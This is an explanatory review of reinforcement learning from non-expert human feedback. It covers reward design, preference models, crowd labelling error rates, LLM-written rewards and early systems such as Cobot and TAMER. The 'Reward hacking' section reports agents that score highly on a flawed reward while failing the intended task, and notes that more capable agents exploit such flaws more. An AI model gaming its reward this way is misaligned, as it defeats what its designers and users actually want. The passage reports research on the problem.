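# Learning from noisy, non-expert human feedback in reinforcement learning

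## What does a learning agent need from people, and what can non-experts give?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. In most applications, a specialist writes the reward function, the rule that produces these scores, and revises it when the agent learns the wrong thing. Other work relies on the judgements of non-experts, people with no training in robotics or reward design who may not know the best way to do the task themselves. Non-experts are easy to find in large numbers, but they make mistakes. How much harm those mistakes do depends a good deal on what the training procedure uses the judgements for.

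The standard terms are easiest to learn from an example. The MIT EECS article *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* describes a robot that has to open a kitchen cabinet. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) built a simulated version of such a kitchen, with a seven-jointed arm, a sliding cabinet, a hinged cabinet and a microwave. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state. Here the state is the position and rotation of the gripper and how far each door is open. The agent then picks an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. Its rule for choosing an action in each state is called the policy, and training changes the policy. An episode is one attempt at the task, from start to finish.

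The agent's objective is the discounted return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward is 1 at the moment the cabinet opens and 0 at every other step, and γ is 0.99. A policy that opens the cabinet at step 50 earns a return of about 0.61, and one that needs 100 steps earns about 0.37, so the faster policy is preferred. An agent can only discover such differences by trying things. When it explores, it takes actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which sometimes means passing over the best action it already knows.

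### The two jobs of a reward function

Torne and colleagues point out that a reward function does two separate things. It determines which behaviour counts as best and how the agent searches for that behaviour.

The two differ most clearly in a goal-reaching task. The designer names a goal state g, such as the cabinet door open at a certain angle. An episode succeeds if the agent is in that state, or within a small distance ε of it, when the episode ends. The policy takes both the current state and the goal as input, and the best policy is the one with the highest probability of finishing at the goal. The matching reward function returns 1 if the current state is g and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, meaning that the agent receives it only on success. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the easier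 way to specify a reward, and it defines success well.

This reward gives the agent almost no guidance. An untrained policy moves the gripper more or less at random, so it almost never grasps the handle and pulls, and nearly every episode returns 0. The learning algorithm favours actions that led to higher returns, but an attempt that brushed the handle gets the same return as one that never came near it.

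*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) reduces the problem to a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, the goal is a particular string, and the reward is −1 at every step until the string matches. Standard algorithms fail once n exceeds 40 because they never receive a reward other than −1. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion strings, but anyone who could compare the current string with the target would need at most 40 flips. The usual remedy is a dense reward, which also scores partial progress. Here, the negative squared distance to the goal works because each correct flip raises the reward by one.

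Torne and colleagues wrote a three-stage dense reward for the full task in the simulated kitchen, which is to open the sliding cabinet, then the microwave, then the hinged cabinet. While the sliding cabinet is shut, the score is minus the sum of the arm's distance to that cabinet, the gap between the door's current and target positions, and two fixed bonuses. Once it is open, the same calculation applies to the microwave, with one bonus subtracted, and then to the hinged cabinet, with none. The person writing such a function must know the order of the stages, have a sensor reading for every door, and choose the size of the bonus. If the bonus is too small, the score falls when the first door opens, because the function starts subtracting the distance to a microwave on the other side of the room.

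So success is often easy to define, but providing the guidance takes expert labour. Untrained people also seem able to help with that guidance, since most people can tell at a glance which of two pictures of the arm looks more promising.

### Forms of help

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and classified the ways people can inform an agent. People can evaluate what the agent did, tell it what to do, or describe the task in general terms, for instance with a rule about which surfaces to avoid. The common forms differ greatly in what they require from the person giving feedback.

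| Form of help | What the person does in the cabinet task | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks which of two pictures is closer to an open cabinet | An eye for progress |
| Score | Rates a single attempt, say from 1 to 5 | An eye for progress and a steady scale |
| Action advice | Names a better move at a given moment | Foresight about where the move leads |
| Correction | Pushes the arm onto a better path, or describes the change | A diagnosis of the fault and a remedy |
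| Demonstration | Steers the arm through the whole task | The complete route and the skill to execute it |

Scores are prone to bias, even though they look as simple as comparisons. Metz and colleagues cite findings that people give more positive than negative ratings, and that earlier ratings influence later ones. In a comparison, each option is a reference point for the other. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons and rankings of observed behaviour to be the most consistent kind of feedback, because people choose among few options and do not have to imagine any behaviour themselves. They infer this from the structure of the task and do not measure it. However, a choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration shows an entire path.

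Steering a robot arm takes skill beyond knowing the goal. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught an arm three tabletop tasks by guiding it with their hands, by joystick and by gesture. The robot then replayed each recording. Picking up a peg and dropping it in a bowl worked in 88% to 99% of replays, depending on the teaching method, but wrapping a cable around a fixture worked in only 49% to 58%. A cable demonstration took over a minute on average by joystick or gesture, against about 24 seconds by hand. The participants had already done the tasks with one of their own hands, and few failures came from misunderstanding the goal. Most were problems such as slipped grasps and poor alignment. The sample is small and the study tested replay, not a learned policy, but it still shows that people who understood a task could fail to get the arm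 to do it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method designed for tasks where a person can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it. For example, nobody can easily show a robot what to do if it has many joints and a body very unlike a human's. The contractors who gave feedback read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per answer on average. The researchers found comparisons easier for people to give than absolute scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people preferred.

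Torne and colleagues asked even less of their volunteers, who opened a web page on a phone or computer, saw two pictures of the kitchen, and clicked on the one closer to completing the task, or on "I don't know". They didn't have to give numerical scores or touch a robot. Thirty pairs took less than two minutes on average, or under four seconds per pair.

The volunteers did have some help from the instructions, which listed the three doors in order and included a video of a successful run. This help matters because judging pictures from the middle of an attempt takes more than recognising an open door. For example, one picture might show the gripper almost touching the cabinet on the hinge side, and another might show it further away but lined up with the handle. The second is closer to success, measured in the moves that remain, but seeing this requires some idea of how the door opens. Comparing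 pictures therefore takes some skill, though much less than writing a reward function or giving a demonstration.

### From comparisons to scores

A click ranks two pictures, while reinforcement learning needs a number for every state. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each item a score s and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

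If picture A, with the gripper on the handle, has a score of 2, and picture B, with the gripper in mid-air, has a score of 1, then the model's probability that a person will choose A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

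In training, the answers are known and the scores are not, so the formula is used in reverse. A neural network assigns a score to each picture, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if a person picks A and 1.31 if a person picks B. An answer of B pushes the two scores closer together. Because the network computes scores from the content of a picture, it can also score pictures that nobody has compared. When the items are clips, the network predicts a reward for each step, and a clip's score is the sum of those rewards. The network is then a learned reward, and training an agent on it is called preference-based reinforcement learning.

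The model assumes that people often make mistakes when two items are close in score and almost never do when the scores are far apart. With a difference of 5, the predicted chance of a wrong answer is below 1%. Christiano and colleagues thought this was too low, since people sometimes misclick or lose attention even when the choice is obvious. They therefore assumed that 10% of answers are coin flips, which raises the predicted chance of error at that difference to nearly 6%.

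### Error and disagreement

A coin flip of this kind is a random error. It falls independently of what the pictures show. Systematic errors recur on the same kinds of case, and Li and colleagues express the difference in one formula. They model a non-expert as a perfect judge whose answer flips with probability N(A, B):

P(non-expert prefers A) = P(judge prefers A) × (1 − N) + P(judge prefers B) × N

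The errors are random if N is a constant and systematic if N depends on what A and B contain. The paper's examples are a pair of nearly identical clips and a pair that differs in a soccer ball so faint that the teacher overlooks it.

Two crowds with the same error rate can harm learning to very different degrees. Suppose each gets 20% of its answers wrong. The first crowd's errors are random, so about four in five people are right on each pair. Everyone in the second crowd prefers a gripper on the hinge side to one lined up with the handle, a choice that appears in a fifth of the pairs, but judges all other pairs correctly. On that fifth everyone is wrong, so asking more people from the same crowd only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

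Some contradictory answers contain no error. Metz and colleagues distinguish random variation and bias from cases where people want different things, as when two members of a household want a robot to put a book on different shelves. A program that fits a single set of scores to both people treats their disagreement as noise. Asking the same person again helps distinguish random errors from preferences, because preferences mostly stay the same while random errors change. Bias is harder to detect because testing for it requires a reference set of correct answers, and somebody has to decide what is correct. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60% and 55% of human labels in two robot-manipulation datasets contradict the programmed reward, and it counts those labels as noise. Guessing would produce only about 50%, which suggests that the annotators may have been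 judging by some other standard.

### Three uses of feedback

A wrong answer affects the agent differently depending on where it enters the training. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the learned reward both defines success and guides the agent towards it. So if people consistently favour the gripper on the hinge side of the cabinet, hovering at the hinge becomes part of what the agent learns to maximise.

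People's answers can also be used only to guide exploration. In Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a method by Torne and colleagues, comparisons influence where the agent explores, while the goal state alone defines success. The same mistake then makes the agent search around the hinge more often than it should, which the researchers claim slows learning without corrupting the policy.

Finally, people can instruct the agent directly through action advice, corrections or demonstrations, which the agent copies or obeys. If a teacher wrongly believes that the door opens from the hinge side and moves the gripper there, the agent learns that movement as correct.

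## How good are the reward functions that experts write?

The usual alternative to asking non-experts is to have a specialist write a dense reward and expect to revise it. The designer writes a formula, trains an agent on it, and changes the formula to fix any problems in the agent's behavior. Torne and colleagues describe this cycle as painstaking and inefficient, and each pass requires another training run. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

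### Tuning the kitchen reward

The staged reward for the simulated kitchen shows how an expert's reward function can go wrong. Its bonus, b, must be large enough that the score rises when the sliding door, which comes first, reaches its target. At that point the gripper is still on the door and only the two bonuses are left to subtract, so the score is about −2b. Once the formula switches to the microwave, the score is −b minus the arm's distance to the microwave and the angle its door still has to turn. The bonus must therefore be larger than the sum of those two. If the gripper is 0.8 metres from the microwave and the microwave door has to turn 0.75 radians (about 43 degrees), the bonus must exceed 1.55. With a bonus of 1, the score drops from −2 to −2.55 when the sliding door reaches its target, so an agent that has never opened the microwave will learn to leave the sliding door just short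 of that target.

The formula also adds metres to radians, which arbitrarily makes a metre of arm travel count as much as 57 degrees of door rotation. As printed, the second stage measures the arm's distance to the microwave's hinge, which would draw the gripper to the side of the door where pulling has the least effect. The formula gives the sliding cabinet a "hinge" as well, so the word may be used loosely, but a designer could easily make this mistake and not notice it until the robot reached for the wrong side of the door.

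### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high score from the reward function as written but fails at the task the designer had in mind. The learning algorithm has worked properly, and the fault is in the reward function.

Booth and colleagues documented an example simple enough to check by hand. Their agent spends 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only at the food, and only if it is not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The agent counts as hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and the true measure of success is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. One expert wrote the following reward for this task:

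| State | True measure | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

While choosing the numbers, the expert explained aloud that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be only hungry than only thirsty. That ranking is reasonable, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over the whole episode. If it stays at the water, it collects 0.3 on almost every step. If it leaves for food nine steps away, the longest route on the smaller of the study's two grids, it arrives still able to eat only about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Otherwise it gets thirsty on the way and loses a point for every step back. By a rough calculation, repeated trips average about zero per step. Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward is to keep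 drinking indefinitely, which means the agent never eats and scores zero on the true measure.

When a written reward function is flawed, more capable agents often earn more of the written reward and less of the true reward than weaker agents do, because they are better at finding the flaw.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

The person who wrote the drinking reward was one of 30 people whom Booth and colleagues recruited from four US research universities. Calling them experts is slightly generous, since the group included 17 PhD students and seven advanced undergraduates, and a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings. The reward consisted of only four numbers, one for each row of the table above. The designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

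Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task for some placement of the food and water. The rewards were correct 83% of the time when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% of the time when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only the easier layouts could therefore have missed the problem.

Most of this trouble was avoidable, since every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, which is 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry. Yet 97% of the experts added guidance of their own. Some ways of adding guidance provably leave the best policy unchanged, but choosing numbers by feel carries no such guarantee. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking how good each state is, as in the drinking reward. Only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate over time. Booth and colleagues point out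 that earlier research had found the same short-sighted habit in non-experts who gave feedback to agents, so a technical education does not seem to remove it.

The study also looked for overfitting, meaning that a reward works well with one learning algorithm or group of settings but poorly with others. Twenty-two experts had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least on the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had passed over a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the passed-over reward led to about 28 fed steps per training episode with the DDQN algorithm, while the submitted reward led to about 0.2.

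The 68% figure sounds worse than it is. A reward counted as better if it led to as few as four more fed steps per 200-step episode with just one of three algorithms. Participants also chose their own algorithm and had money at stake in getting the best result from it, so it made sense for them to fit the reward to that algorithm.

The study's computational experiments give cleaner evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards with Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and ranked the rewards by the true measure. They then repeated the process, changing only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that the experts had written, all of them correct on easy layouts. The correlations between pairs of algorithms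 ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. At least in this one toy task, you can therefore tell very little about whether a reward suits one algorithm from whether it suits another.

Some of the same researchers had earlier applied eight simple sanity checks to reward functions from published work on autonomous driving, and found flaws in nearly all of them. All the publications in their survey reported designing the reward by trial and error. The designers had far more than an hour in a notebook, so haste cannot be the whole explanation.

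Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions. The first defines the true problem and stays fixed. The second is a setting of the learning algorithm, which the designer can change freely to speed up learning. Researchers can then compare algorithms using the first function, which nobody has tuned to favour one of them.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a short task description and the source code of a simulated environment, and asked it to write a reward function as code. GPT-4 produced 16 candidates. The system trained an agent on each one and measured the agent's success with a score, F. It then returned the best candidate to GPT-4, along with a summary of how each term in the reward had changed during training, and asked for 16 new versions. Each search had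 five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 candidate rewards. When they removed the summaries and gave GPT-4 only the values of F, the average score on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, comparing GPT-4's rewards with dense rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks. They report that GPT-4's rewards outperformed the experts' on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to count ties as wins. In the detailed results, GPT-4's rewards matched or exceeded the experts' on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 in the other, which involves two robot hands, and these add up to 24 of the 29 tasks, or 83%.

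The comparison favoured the humans in that every agent learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm, using settings that the benchmarks' developers had tuned to suit the human rewards. But GPT-4 also had an advantage, because its search selected among hundreds of candidates using the same score that decided the final comparison, and the human designers were not given a similar number of attempts. GPT-4's first-round rewards were worse than the human ones on average, and overtook them only as the search went on. When Ma and colleagues began the search from a human reward, the result beat both the human reward and the ordinary search on every task they tried. They suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

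People still have to supply F. For the two-handed tasks, F is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and for the others it is a formula that came with the benchmark. F can miss things people care about. In one experiment, a person taught a simulated humanoid to run by describing what was wrong with each attempt. The resulting agent ran a little slower than the one trained on the best reward from the automatic search, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred its gait, which was steadier and looked safer.

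Later work has tried to automate more of the cycle. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) identifies Eureka's key limitation as its dependence on F, a human-engineered "oracle", and presents a method intended to remove that dependence. *RDA* (2026) addresses the step in which the designer watches the agent. Eureka's summaries contain only statistics about each reward term, whereas RDA uses a model that can interpret images to examine the agent's movements and work out which part of the task failed. For a matched comparison, RDA's developers ran Eureka with the newer GPT-5. Their prompt already included rules of thumb from human reward designers, with instructions to scale every term to between 0 and 1 and to add a large one-time reward on success.

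Eureka has become a standard baseline. *MLREF* (2026) tests its method against Eureka and a second automated system, RF-Agent, each with a budget of 80 training runs. But beating an earlier program is only indirect evidence about human experts, and if a program wins by searching longer, the result may reflect its search budget more than the quality of anyone's ideas.

### What counts as a fair expert baseline

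Papers often present non-expert feedback as a replacement for an expert's reward, so judging the feedback requires a fair comparison with that reward. An expert's first draft is a poor baseline because experts revise their rewards. Even in a one-hour session, the participants in Booth and colleagues' study tried 4.1 different rewards on average. In a fair comparison, the expert would have time to revise the reward with the same learning algorithm that the final test will use. Researchers would score every method on a separate measure of success, since a tuned reward can still describe the wrong task. They would also count the expert's hours and the extra training runs, because avoiding them is a large part of the case for asking non-experts.

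Torne and colleagues compared HuGE with PPO trained on dense rewards like the kitchen formula, and HuGE did better on most tasks. They say they did no reward engineering for either method. Their result is good evidence that human guidance can make up for a crude reward, but it doesn't show how HuGE would compare with PPO trained on a formula that an expert had spent a week fixing.

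## How often are non-experts wrong, and on what?

Researchers usually judge non-experts' answers against a game's score or an expert-written reward function, so the error rates they report are only as reliable as that standard. A rate can describe one person's answers or a group's vote, and researchers who reuse these figures can easily confuse the two.

### Where the 12% to 37% range comes from

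To simulate non-experts, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) gave most of the users in *Crowd-PrefRL* error rates between 15% and 40%. They justified this with a range of 12% to 37% from an earlier experiment with real people, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) describe in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*.

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings of partly trained agents playing, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare them. The workers read a short description of the game's goal, watched two recordings side by side, and chose the better performance or answered "Not Sure". The researchers collected six answers per pair and checked the most common one against the game's score. They dropped pairs where the vote was tied or "Not Sure" was the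 most common answer, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

The main text of the paper gives the accuracy of these votes as 63% to 88%, which is the source of the 12% to 37% error range. But in the appendix, the accuracy for Enduro, a racing game, is only 58.6%. The full range of error is therefore 12% to 41%, with an average of 24% across the eight games.

All of these figures describe a vote among six people, after the researchers had removed the most doubtful pairs. Chhan and colleagues apply the range to individuals and then combine the answers of 7, 11 or 15 of them, but the individual workers were probably wrong more often than that. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, a vote that is right 88% of the time could come from people who are each right only about two-thirds of the time. However, Brown and colleagues regarded their labels as a worst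 case, because some workers may have clicked at random to get paid.

The error rate was also a poor predictor of how much the wrong labels hurt the agent's score. On Beam Rider, where 37% of the crowd's labels were wrong, the agent trained on them scored about 3,460, slightly more than the 3,340 it reached with a perfectly accurate ranking. On Enduro, where 41% were wrong, it scored almost nothing, compared with 587 for the accurate ranking. These scores are the best of three training runs per game, so the small difference on Beam Rider means little, but the gap on Enduro is too large to dismiss.

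### A crowd of 2,033 people and a perfect labeller

Most researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning test their methods with a synthetic labeller, a program that looks up each clip's total reward and always picks the clip with the higher one. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared such a program with 2,033 people from 46 countries in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). The agent was a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to stand, walk or run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or answer that they could not tell. The majority answer became the label, and each round added 100 labelled pairs to the training data.

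The crowd could judge the same 200 pairs three times, once for each task, because the agent had not learned anything about any of the tasks before the first round. The researchers dropped 27 pairs people could not judge. On the rest, the crowd's label matched the synthetic one on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Not all of the mismatches are mistakes, because the synthetic labeller never produced a tie, so every pair the crowd called equal counts as a mismatch.

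Metcalf and colleagues then measured how well the trained agents performed. In the table below, a score of 1 means the agent earned as much of the expert's reward as an agent trained directly on that reward for the same number of steps.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly after the first round | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Synthetic | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
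| Average up to the last round (step 190,000) | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round (to step 500,000) | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Agents trained on the crowd's labels did better at the start, even though those labels differed from the "perfect" synthetic ones on at least a quarter of the pairs. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. Early in training, both clips of the robot are usually bad, and the synthetic labeller picks a winner based on a trivial difference in reward. A person can call the clips equal, which keeps that difference out of the learned reward. The two kinds of label agreed least on running, which also had the smallest difference in performance, so agents can perform similarly even when the labels often disagree.

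After the last round, the crowd's agents fell behind. The researchers suggest that people have trouble guiding an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. However, people agreed with each other more in the last round than in the first, which the researchers elsewhere take as a sign that choosing became easier. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45.

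The standing task is the most puzzling. By the eighth round, people agreed strongly on most pairs, yet over the course of training their labels matched the synthetic ones less often than in either of the other tasks, and the final gap in performance was the largest (0.61 against 0.96). Confused people would have disagreed with one another, so a more natural reading is that the crowd shared an idea of good standing that differed from the programmed one. Agents got no credit for matching that idea, because Metcalf and colleagues scored every agent with the same function that had produced the synthetic labels.

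They also checked whether agreement could identify the useful labels. They trained separate agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, and 100 chosen at random. The high-agreement pairs gave scores of 0.55 for standing, 0.56 for walking and 1.08 for running, against 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for the random pairs. Selecting for agreement lowered the scores on two tasks, and the gain on the third was within the normal variation between runs. The low-agreement pairs did worst on every task, at 0.44, 0.49 and 0.87.

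This was a hard setting for such a filter. Only about 30 pairs in the first round drew even moderate agreement, so people were divided on most of the "high-agreement" set. The top and bottom sets also shared 27 pairs, because only 173 pairs were usable. The same selection might work better in later rounds, where agreement is more common, although the crowd's agents fell behind after those rounds.

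### When people contradict the reward

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports the highest mismatch rates, 60% and 55%, on two Adroit datasets, pen-human and pen-cloned. In both, a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen to a given orientation.

The labels cover only 100 pairs of clips. Labels chosen by coin toss would contradict the programmed reward on at least 60 pairs about 3% of the time, and on at least 55 pairs about 18% of the time. The excess over 50% is therefore weak evidence that the annotators were following a different standard. Still, the labels have little positive relation to the programmed reward.

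The researchers conclude that the quality of these labels is the main limit on their results. Their method still scored 70 and 89 on the two datasets, while a rival method, LiRE, scored 4.5 and 14 with the same labels. These scores don't prove that the labels were good, because their method also learns from a store of recorded behaviour and, for the pen task, includes a component that imitates it. But a 60% error rate would normally lead a learner away from the goal, so it would be worth finding out what the annotators were looking at.

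People can disagree with a programmed reward without making a mistake. Suppose the reward in the kitchen is minus the gripper's distance from the cabinet handle, in metres, at each step. In clip A, the gripper starts 1 metre away and moves 0.1 metres closer each step until it is 0.6 metres away, for a total of −4. In clip B, it starts 0.2 metres away and drifts out to 0.6 at the same rate, for a total of −2. A synthetic labeller prefers B, but most people would probably prefer A because the gripper is moving towards the handle.

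*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) formalises this second way of judging as regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. The researchers simulated preferences based on regret and on summed reward, then fitted each set with the matching model. Regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size. The simulations can't show how people judge, but if people do judge by regret, their answers are informative, and a researcher who checks them against summed reward will mark some correct answers as wrong.

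In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe a similar habit of giving credit for progress and for behaviour that may lead to success later. They think this is why agents trained by people sometimes did better than agents trained with synthetic labels in experiments by Christiano and colleagues.

A person's answer also depends on what they expect the agent to do next, so two people with the same goal can give opposite answers about the same clips. If a robot arm reaches over an open microwave door, someone who thinks the arm is skilled may see a useful shortcut, while someone who thinks it is clumsy may expect a collision. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly affected preferences, and simple interventions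 changed those beliefs.

Some tasks have no correct answer. Metz and colleagues note that a true reward function might not exist where people judge by taste. Experts also disagree with one another, so their answers are an imperfect standard. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language-model study in which each choice was among four texts, so guessing would have given 25% agreement. Freelance workers agreed with the researchers on 38% of items in one task and 46% in another, but the researchers agreed with one another on only 60% of a small sample.

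### Why people make mistakes

People also make real mistakes, but researchers have listed the causes much more often than they have measured them. Kaufmann and colleagues, who reviewed the field in 2023, knew of no reinforcement learning study that had measured the effect of fatigue, distraction, or habits such as always clicking the same side.

Researchers' models, including the Bradley-Terry model, most often attribute errors to near-identical clips, but the human evidence for this is indirect. Metcalf and colleagues found the least agreement in the first round, when the clips showed mostly aimless movement. Christiano and colleagues found that an agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of the game Q*bert, and suspected that the short clips were confusing. Longer clips did not eliminate errors in Brown and colleagues' experiment, where workers watched recordings of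 whole games and their votes on Q*bert were still wrong 24% of the time. None of these studies measured how the chance of an error changes as two clips become more alike.

People can misjudge behaviour when they cannot see the relevant details. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an OpenAI experiment in which the learned reward failed to capture the desired behaviour because people could not judge depth in a flat video. This error is systematic because everyone who watches the same video lacks the same information. Nobody reported how many labels it affected.

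The evidence on fatigue comes from survey research, where people's answers changed markedly late in a long session. Metcalf and colleagues' participants judged 138 pairs on average, and one judged 1,897. Data like these could show whether accuracy falls as a person judges more pairs, but the paper doesn't report such an analysis.

People's standards may drift as they label. For example, a mediocre clip may look good after a run of terrible ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study of hate speech labelling that found some evidence of it. In Metcalf and colleagues' walking and running tasks, ties became less common early in training and then more common again. The clips also changed during training, so we can't tell from this pattern whether people's standards did.

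**Misread instructions.** Researchers try to prevent misunderstandings with long guidelines, in-person sessions, or a chat window for questions, but Kaufmann and colleagues cite no figures on how often misunderstandings occur. In what looks like one example, Metcalf and colleagues noticed that the robot people had trained to walk was running, since both of its feet left the ground at once. The crowd may have overlooked the instruction, missed the detail in the video, or not cared about the difference.

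Carelessness is equally hard to measure. In the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues reviewed, performance bonuses often failed to improve the quality of labels, and higher pay sometimes produced more labels but not better ones. Christiano and colleagues found that Atari agents trained on human labels often performed about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. They suggested that the difference might come from mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, or an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels on a few kinds of situation. They did not try to separate these possible causes.

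### What random flips leave out

Researchers commonly test a method against human error by flipping some synthetic labels at random. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) found that existing methods often did poorly when simulated teachers gave wrong answers, and later researchers have promoted their methods as robust to error. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) tests error rates of up to 20%. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* also goes up to 20% in its main test and calls this realistic, although its human labels contradict the reward far more often.

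*Similarity as Reward Alignment* cites about 25% as a realistic rate of disagreement between human labellers, which is different from their error rate. If two people make independent errors at the same rate, a 25% chance of disagreeing means that each is wrong about 15% of the time. The disagreement rate doesn't count mistakes that they share, because they agree on those.

The bigger problem is the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose each of the 50 people judging a pair in Metcalf and colleagues' study had independently picked the wrong clip 40% of the time. The majority would then have been wrong on only about 6% of pairs. The actual crowd disagreed with the synthetic labels on 25% to 42% of pairs in the first round. Ties account for some of that difference, but independent errors cannot account for the rest. It must come from something people had in common, either a shared mistake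 or a shared standard.

Random flips simulate misclicks and inattention reasonably well. Brown and colleagues also tried a slightly more realistic test on a simulated hopping robot. They swapped neighbours in a ranked list of recordings, so the errors fell mostly on pairs of similar quality. Their method still worked with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Neither test covers the case where most people shown the same two clips prefer the one with the lower programmed reward.

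## What happens when non-experts' answers become the reward?

The most direct way to use people's feedback is to replace the reward function with it, so the agent learns to do whatever earns approval. Researchers tried this with untrained people well before neural networks dominated the field. Two early systems revealed habits in how people give rewards, and later methods still have to deal with them.

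### Cobot and TAMER

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program of the same name in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Cobot spent most of its time in a virtual living room with five to twenty users. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, raising a topic, introducing two people, or starting a "roll call", a word game in which users sign up to a shared complaint. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands. The system also counted a hug as weak praise and a spank as weak punishment. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions.

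A rising average reward normally shows that an agent is learning, but Cobot's average reward fell. The researchers attribute this to users' tastes drifting as the novelty wore off, and to users no longer rewarding Cobot once it had learned their preferences. The most active trainer, User M, gave 594 of the rewards and punishments. Cobot's learned policy for User M chose roll calls 99% of the time, in line with that feedback. User M nevertheless gave feedback less often as the experiment went on, so a user's silence could mean satisfaction.

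Most users gave little feedback. Of the 254 users, 218 rewarded or punished Cobot 20 times or fewer, and for the vast majority the learned policy stayed close to random choice. Isbell and colleagues had expected a few enthusiasts to dominate, so they had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and mix the policies of whoever was in the room. This stopped User M from setting the reward for everyone, but Cobot then had to learn each person's tastes from that person's feedback alone.

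Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, gave each agent a single trainer, who watched it play Tetris and sent positive or negative signals after its moves. The agent predicted these signals from how a move changed 22 features of the board, such as the column heights and the number of holes. After each signal, it adjusted the weight w of every feature:

new w = old w + α × (signal given − signal predicted) × change in the feature

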